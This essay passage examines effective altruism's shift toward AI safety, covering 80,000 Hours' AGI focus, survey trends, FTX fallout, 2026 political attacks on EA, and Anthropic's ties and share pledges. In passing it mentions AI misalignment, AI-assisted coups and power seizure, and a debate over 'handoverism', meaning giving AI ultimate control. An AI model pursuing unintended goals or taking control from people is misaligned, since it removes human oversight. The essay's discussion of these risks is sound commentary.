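In March 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to helping people "safely navigate" the arrival of AGI. It explained in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AGI might come much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that people had a limited period in which to influence it before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. It added that few people were working on the risks, and it thought it could direct more people to that work.

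80,000 Hours stopped, or nearly stopped, researching careers outside AI, and said it would probably publish no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It also cut back on building the EA community. It kept its old material online but promoted it less, and it still listed other jobs on its job board but set a higher bar for them. Work on pandemics still qualified if it would help the arrival of AGI go well. The change was smaller for its one-on-one advisers because they already prioritized people interested in AI.

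The announcement drew long replies on the EA Forum, and some of the most pointed came from people who shared the organisation's concern about AI. One critic, who worked on AI full time and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, argued in a comment on the post (80,000 Hours, 2025) that central EA organisations should not commit to a single cause. He wrote that the case for putting existential risk above every other cause might depend on accepting long shots of the kind that troubled Beckstead, and that it would be prudent to give some weight to causes that don't depend on them. A staff member answered that the risk from AGI was high enough to justify the priority without such long shots, though one might have to care somewhat about beings who do not yet exist. The critic found this reasonable but still mildly disagreed.

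Another commenter regretted losing an adviser that people of any persuasion could trust. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a reputation that smaller services could not quickly match, and she wanted it to launch the AI work under a separate name. Its staff had considered a second website, but replied that it would need years to find an audience. They also said that an organisation that believed AI was the most urgent problem should make this obvious on its main site. They added that the career guide would still teach readers to compare causes for themselves, and hoped that other groups, such as Probably Good, would serve people with different interests.

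Critics also expected fewer newcomers to EA. A student who had moved from clinical medicine into biosecurity wrote that browsing the site's list of problems had prompted the move, and that with an AI-only site they would more likely than not have stayed out of EA. This is one person's guess, but staff accepted that they would probably lose part of their old audience. They thought they might gain others, such as older people moved by urgency. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, said the organisation existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. A critic who worked in global health replied that, whatever its purpose, the organisation was one of the main ways people entered EA.

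Some members preferred the new arrangement because it was transparent. One wrote that EA institutions had emphasised AI for years while presenting themselves as broader, and that a plain announcement made it easier for young people to form their own opinions. This transparency answers part of the bait-and-switch charge, at least for 80,000 Hours, because a student who opens its site today can see what the organisation wants them to work on.

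It is harder to see what would make 80,000 Hours reverse the decision. In its announcement, the organisation set a fairly high threshold for changing strategy and named no specific measure. It promised only to watch for signs that the strategy was failing, such as new information about the course of AI. A forum member asked it to name a condition in advance, for example that it would broaden its work again if AI models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030.

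The original announcement by 80,000 Hours (2025) called AGI plausible "by 2030". In early 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above one half. It kept the same strategy. A delay of a few years does little to weaken the case for working on AI now, but 80,000 Hours has not said how long a delay would change its strategy.

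80,000 Hours has also sought readers who would not look for its advice online. Its *Half-year update* (2026) announced a new edition of its career guide with Penguin Random House, for sale in bookshops from May 2026. The new edition adds two chapters on AI, which cover AI's effects on jobs and why 80,000 Hours considers it the most pressing issue facing society.

### Conferences and the handbook

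EA Global, the movement's main conference series, featured AI prominently from early on. In August 2015 it met at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, where Musk, Bostrom and Stuart Russell appeared on a panel about AI. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who sympathised with EA, covered the event for Vox and reported with concern that existential risk had dominated the weekend. He argued that when a calculation involves numbers as large as Bostrom's, a donor can justify almost anything by choosing a tiny probability that nobody can check. He also suspected that a movement with so many computer scientists found it too easy to believe that computer science would save the world.

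Matthews was describing the speakers and discussions at one event. In that year's survey of the movement, global health was still clearly the members' top cause. The conference was therefore a better guide to which causes EA's prominent figures were moving toward than to what most members thought.

A similar gap caused a dispute in 2018, when CEA published the second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, a set of readings for newcomers. The book gave AI much more space than any other cause and included little on why many members favoured global health or animal welfare. Members complained that CEA was treating its staff's priorities as the movement's. CEA later accepted the criticism and listed the book among its mistakes.

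CEA has since tried to separate its support for the community from its staff's views on causes, though not at every event. In February 2024 it held a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on global catastrophic risks, while that year's London conference was open to all causes. When 80,000 Hours changed its focus in 2025, the chief of staff to CEA's head wrote that CEA would remain "principles-first", meaning it would try to increase the number of people who apply EA's principles and let them decide what those principles imply.

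### What members believe

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 EA Survey. AI risk and global health had equal average ratings, and about 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. Slightly more people called AI risk a top priority (35%) than global health (30%). Biosecurity and animal welfare followed closely.

In 2015 global health led by a wide margin. Ratings for most causes then rose until 2020 and fell afterwards, but AI risk and animal welfare kept rising. Since 2022 these two have been the only causes to gain.

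Respondents also said how they would divide EA's resources. On average, they gave about 37% to causes that help people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes, which the survey defined to include catastrophic risks, and 24% to animals. Compared with Moore's estimates of actual spending in 2025, members wanted somewhat more for catastrophic risks, less for global health and more than twice as much for animals. The two sets of categories do not match exactly, but the largest disagreement between members and funders does not seem to be about AI.

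People who were highly engaged with EA gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged people gave 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term help. The movement's events, reading and advice may persuade people to prioritize longtermist causes. Alternatively, people who already care about AI may become more engaged because EA offers them more jobs, grants and companionship, while supporters of global health can give to GiveWell every year without attending any events.

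The rise of AI as a priority does not seem to come from a growing belief in longtermism. Agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while the rating for AI rose. People who agree with longtermism are still much more likely to put AI first, but arguments based on people alive today, or the progress of AI itself, may explain some of the recent increase.

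In the 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they had switched cause since joining EA, most often away from global poverty and towards the long-term future. A staff member at 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that the organisation had long ranked existential risk higher than the community did, and that this had influenced the community. The timing fits that account, since the organisations shifted first and members' average views followed over about eight years.

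However, the surveys cannot establish how much of the change was persuasion. Suppose a movement has 100 members, of whom 70 put poverty first and 30 put AI first. The split becomes 40 to 60 if 30 poverty supporters change their minds, but also if 30 of them leave and 30 AI supporters join. Each survey gives only the totals for the people who chose to answer that year. The 2019 question about switching helps, but it reached only people who had stayed, so it would have missed someone who joined to fight malaria, found the conferences full of talk about AI and drifted away.

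Researchers could separate these explanations by following people from the year they join effective altruism, including those who leave. They would also need to ask what each person had read, attended or been paid to do before changing cause, because someone who moves into AI safety after winning a grant may have been convinced by an argument years earlier.

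## The dispute over the tie between effective altruism and AI safety

On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's largest donors and for a time its public face. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, traces his personal ties to EA back to a 2012 lunch with William MacAskill, who became his moral adviser. EA had grown steadily until 2022, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), but the collapse badly damaged it.

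People in AI safety now had a reason to drop the EA label, because having to explain a link to a fraudster would not help a researcher persuade a politician to take AI risk seriously. They also needed EA less. Interest in AI surged at about the same time, and AI safety acquired its own fellowships, employers and student groups, so people could make a career in it without joining EA.

Some people had argued for more distance between EA and AI safety before the FTX scandal. In June 2022 Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, advised people recruiting for work on existential risk to talk more about the risk and less about EA and longtermism. MacAskill (2025) wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that this may have been good advice at the time, but that FTX and the AI boom had since pushed people too far from EA.

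FTX still causes trouble for the movement. In 2026 Manifund, an EA fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and, like him, had been convicted of fraud. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), the appointment caused an uproar.

### The 2025 debate inside the movement

By 2025 many people who had once called themselves effective altruists said only that they worked on AI safety. In an essay on the EA Forum that year, one member called the trend a tidal wave and warned that these people were leaving behind EA's central question of how to do the most good. The writer accepted that dropping the label could help them find allies, but argued that AI safety was supposed to be a means of doing the most good, and that people who stop asking the question may not notice when their work no longer serves that purpose.

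The writer's main worry was that an organisation might tone down its message to attract talented staff and meet officials, planning to use the influence it gained against existential risk later. A commenter described several ways this could go wrong. The organisation might always see more influence to gain and never start using what it has. It might hire outsiders for their connections, then find that their priorities had replaced its own. Its staff might come to want the approval of people in government or industry, who don't particularly admire work on preventing extinction.

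The essay offered little evidence that this was already happening. The writer described a retreat of about 25 people where only three or four were vegetarian, when they would once have expected about 70%, but had fictionalised the event. The writer's stronger evidence was that they had repeatedly met people who had finished an introductory AI safety course but seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. The writer did not think the movement was in crisis yet.

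Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, shared several of these worries but denied that her organisation had declared the analysis finished. She replied that 80,000 Hours had always needed a measurable proxy for doing good. It used to count career changes in general, and would now count people helping AGI go well. She added that its chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), coups carried out with AI, and the rights of digital minds. She said the website would also keep teaching readers to think about scale and impact, even if this put some off.

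Koehler's reply shows that 80,000 Hours still sets priorities, but within a narrower range. The essay called for people to keep weighing AI against malaria and factory farming, but 80,000 Hours had largely stopped researching careers outside AI.

MacAskill proposed a different direction. Some people in AI safety regarded EA as a "legacy movement" that had done its job, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He thought EA should help society through the whole transition to AGI, including problems that AI safety groups usually leave out. His list included:

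- the welfare and rights of AI systems, if they turn out to have interests of their own
- the character that developers should give an AI, and when it should refuse instructions
- AI-driven persuasion, and its effects on what people believe
- the use of AI by a small group to seize power
- the rules for settling and using space.

He suggested that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30% or more over time. Work on global health, animal welfare and AI safety would continue.

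MacAskill's argument rested on neglectedness, which had once been a reason to work on AI safety itself. By 2025, a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year at some employers, including shares, and fellowships trained a steady supply of recruits. Hardly anyone was preparing people to work on AI welfare or the risk of AI-assisted coups. MacAskill also pointed out that a typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs three years to contribute much to AI safety. A student who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028, too late to help if AGI came very soon, but work on rights or the distribution of power would still matter after AGI arrived.

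MacAskill conceded that these fields had few organisations to join. He also conceded that his argument looks weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because preventing it would then matter more than almost anything else. A commenter objected that he undervalued practical work. Charities started within EA were growing, and GiveWell had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill agreed that these were successes, but replied that EA's question is whether people are doing the most good, and that the answer would probably change as AI transformed the world.

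MacAskill makes a good case that these problems are neglected. He says much less about what another million dollars or another hundred people would achieve, and neglect alone does not make work on a problem a good use of money. He compares their position to that of AI takeover risk around 2014, when Karnofsky still doubted there was useful work to fund.

### Present harms and the race to build AI

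Critics outside EA object to the tie for reasons that partly contradict one another. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) appeared in Wired 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy. In it, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on discrimination by AI systems, wrote that EA was driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". She noted that 80,000 Hours ranked technical AI safety and AI governance as its top two careers, and that billionaires were paying for efforts to stop an AGI apocalypse.

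AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, points to $336 million from Open Philanthropy for research on preventing misalignment. But this total does not show that people harmed by AI today lost anything. Open Philanthropy's main alternatives were bed nets and animal welfare, so without AI safety the money might not have gone to research on discrimination. To show a loss, critics would need to find a funder, university or regulator that dropped such work to make room for work on extinction risk. Effects on careers are harder to trace, because a student whom 80,000 Hours drew into AI safety might otherwise have studied biased algorithms.

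Gebru's claim about the race is harder to dismiss. People worried about AI risk founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and now competes with the leading AI companies. A commenter on MacAskill's essay listed Anthropic's position at the frontier, "with ongoing EA influence", among the movement's recent achievements. Anthropic argues that it creates a "race to the top" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety too. For this to make AI safer overall, rivals must have adopted precautions they would otherwise have skipped, and those precautions must reduce the danger by more than the extra competition increases it. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

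### Alarm and regulation

Trump administration officials accuse EA of holding AI back, which is nearly the reverse of Gebru's complaint. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

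Within days, EA was a political target. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology dangerous. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, said organisations tied to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. In a memo, the White House mocked the movement's interest in animal welfare, accusing it of preferring "shrimp over families".

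Other critics described an organised campaign. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) called EA the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. *INVESTIGATION*, a report for The Stanford Review (Wang, 2026), alleged that EA's political committees, funders and research groups had planned to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AGI long before he joined the industry, and that an EA network had helped him stage his exit. But Goertzel also thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

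A related theory is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share prices or to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had once advised discretion about existential risk, replied to it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He pointed out that several company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

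This is good evidence against a corporate plot, but it only partly answers Sacks and Wang, who blame a movement and its donors. EA funders pay for many organisations that want stricter rules on AI. But environmental and gun-rights groups also coordinate, and that is little evidence of whether their claims are true. To show that EA manufactured the alarm, critics would need evidence that its members exaggerate what they privately believe, or that concern disappears outside the groups they fund. The survey counts against concern being confined to those groups.

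Public opinion has not moved the way the administration wanted. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the attacks on EA began. The poll makes it harder to present fear of AI as an eccentric belief of a small movement, though it doesn't show that the public is right or that EA had no part in persuading it.

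### Closeness to AI companies

Connor Williams makes the opposite charge to Sacks in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Williams argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing humanity's future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead the opposition instead. Sacks and Williams can both be partly right, because EA has no central leadership and its members include people who campaign for regulation and people who work at the companies it would apply to.

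In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) calls the belief that people should give ultimate control to a powerful AI "handoverism". Williams describes it as mainstream within EA and cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that he or the company supports it. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he does, and finds other Anthropic leaders more explicit.

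The question behind the estimate should be clearer. Someone may expect AI to eventually make many decisions, under rules that people can change, without wanting humanity to give up control for good. Some of the causes MacAskill proposes, such as preventing AI-assisted coups and the gradual disempowerment of humans, aim to stop people losing control. But he also wants EA to study the political rights of AIs, and a critic could reasonably ask how much power those rights would give them.

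The charge of closeness is easier to examine, and Anthropic is the best place to do it.

### Anthropic as a test case

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many came from EA.

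Anthropic's founders were interested in effective giving before they started the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charities did the most good, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Amodei was prominent in EA's early days but now distances himself from it. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

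Joe Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) looks back on his almost seven years of work on the beliefs behind the funder's AI spending. Colleagues once summed up those beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". His team wanted sceptical outsiders to be able to check its reasoning, as they could check GiveWell's reports on bed nets.

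A job like that gives someone worried about AI a direct way to influence a leading model, which a grantmaker lacks. It also means a person who helped a major funder judge the danger from AI now works for a company that profits from AI. His case shows how closely AI grantmakers and AI companies are connected, but it is not evidence that his views changed to suit his employer.

Anthropic and much of the AI safety community split despite the company's links to EA. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Anthropic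 responded that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

Opinion in the safety community is more mixed than the protest suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), but considers that culture inadequate. He thinks Anthropic looks good if careful engineering by people who care about safety is enough to make AI safe, but if the problem is much harder, being better than its competitors may not help. He was also unimpressed by the company's leaked draft of an AI bill, which would have overridden so many state laws that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

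### What the shares could do to people's judgement

After the share sale, Anthropic's ties to EA involved very large sums. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KQED reports, 5% of all the shares would be worth $75 billion, nearly 40 times the total Moore counted for all effective giving in 2025. For every 1% of the company that the co-founders own, their pledge would add $12 billion. These amounts will change with the share price, and a pledge to give money away does not commit anyone to EA causes. Torres, who calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", expects billions of dollars to reach the movement anyway. A year before the sale, MacAskill also expected hundreds of people whose wealth depended on AI to give billions in total.

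Pledging to donate does not remove an Anthropic employee's temptation to think well of the company. Suppose an employee owns $10 million in shares and has promised 80% to buy malaria nets, at $5,000 for each life saved. The gift would save 1,600 people. A pause in AI development that halved the share price would cost the employee $1 million personally and mean 800 fewer lives saved. The pledge therefore gives them a second reason to hope that a pause is unnecessary. If they planned to give to AI safety instead, they could tell themselves that Anthropic's success was paying for the solution.

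The shares could also affect people who own none. A research group that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's staff may soften a critical report or study another company instead. A charity that holds donated shares loses money if its own warnings lower their price. Jacobin complains that EA's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. In AI safety, this would be especially worrying if the people checking Anthropic's work came to depend on money made from the company's growth.

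There are good reasons to expect bias, but so far little direct evidence of it. Comparing shareholders with everyone else would prove little, because people who trust Anthropic are more likely to work there and the most worried employees may leave. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people about specific questions, such as the chance of catastrophe or the merits of a bill, before they receive shares, while they hold them and after they sell. They could also compare what similar safety groups publish about Anthropic and its rivals before and after some of the groups receive money from Anthropic's shareholders. If people's opinions of Anthropic rose with their holdings while their opinions of other companies stayed the same, the case for bias would be strong.

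A few people have put their convictions ahead of their wealth, which shows that owning shares does not keep everyone quiet. According to Goertzel, Coxon resigned two months before he would have gained full rights to his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave up a large part of his family's wealth to speak freely about AI. Speaking out can therefore be expensive, and there is no way to count the people who decided to say nothing.

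### The Centre for Effective Altruism's answer

Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, sees the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement to people newly curious about it. He told the news agency AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He also argued that global health has received much more money than AI for many years.

Robinson is right about the money up to 2025, and members still rate global health as highly as AI risk. But his answer does not address the criticism from Gebru and Williams, who object to what EA has done in AI. Buying bed nets neither slows the race between AI companies nor makes the movement more independent of them. MacAskill, by contrast, suspects that EA's communications staff want to play down AI, and he thinks the movement should be proud of having noticed its importance early.

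Robinson told AFP that EA was "on an up right now", pointing to attendance at EA Global in New York in October 2026. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the conference, said that EA's focus on AI had once put him off and that he had been "totally wrong about it". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, said that people in the movement shared values but could interpret them differently. Coefficient Giving has already committed roughly equal amounts to AI and GiveWell's charities for 2026. If Anthropic's shareholders direct their coming donations mainly to AI safety, Robinson's argument about where the money goes will soon no longer hold.
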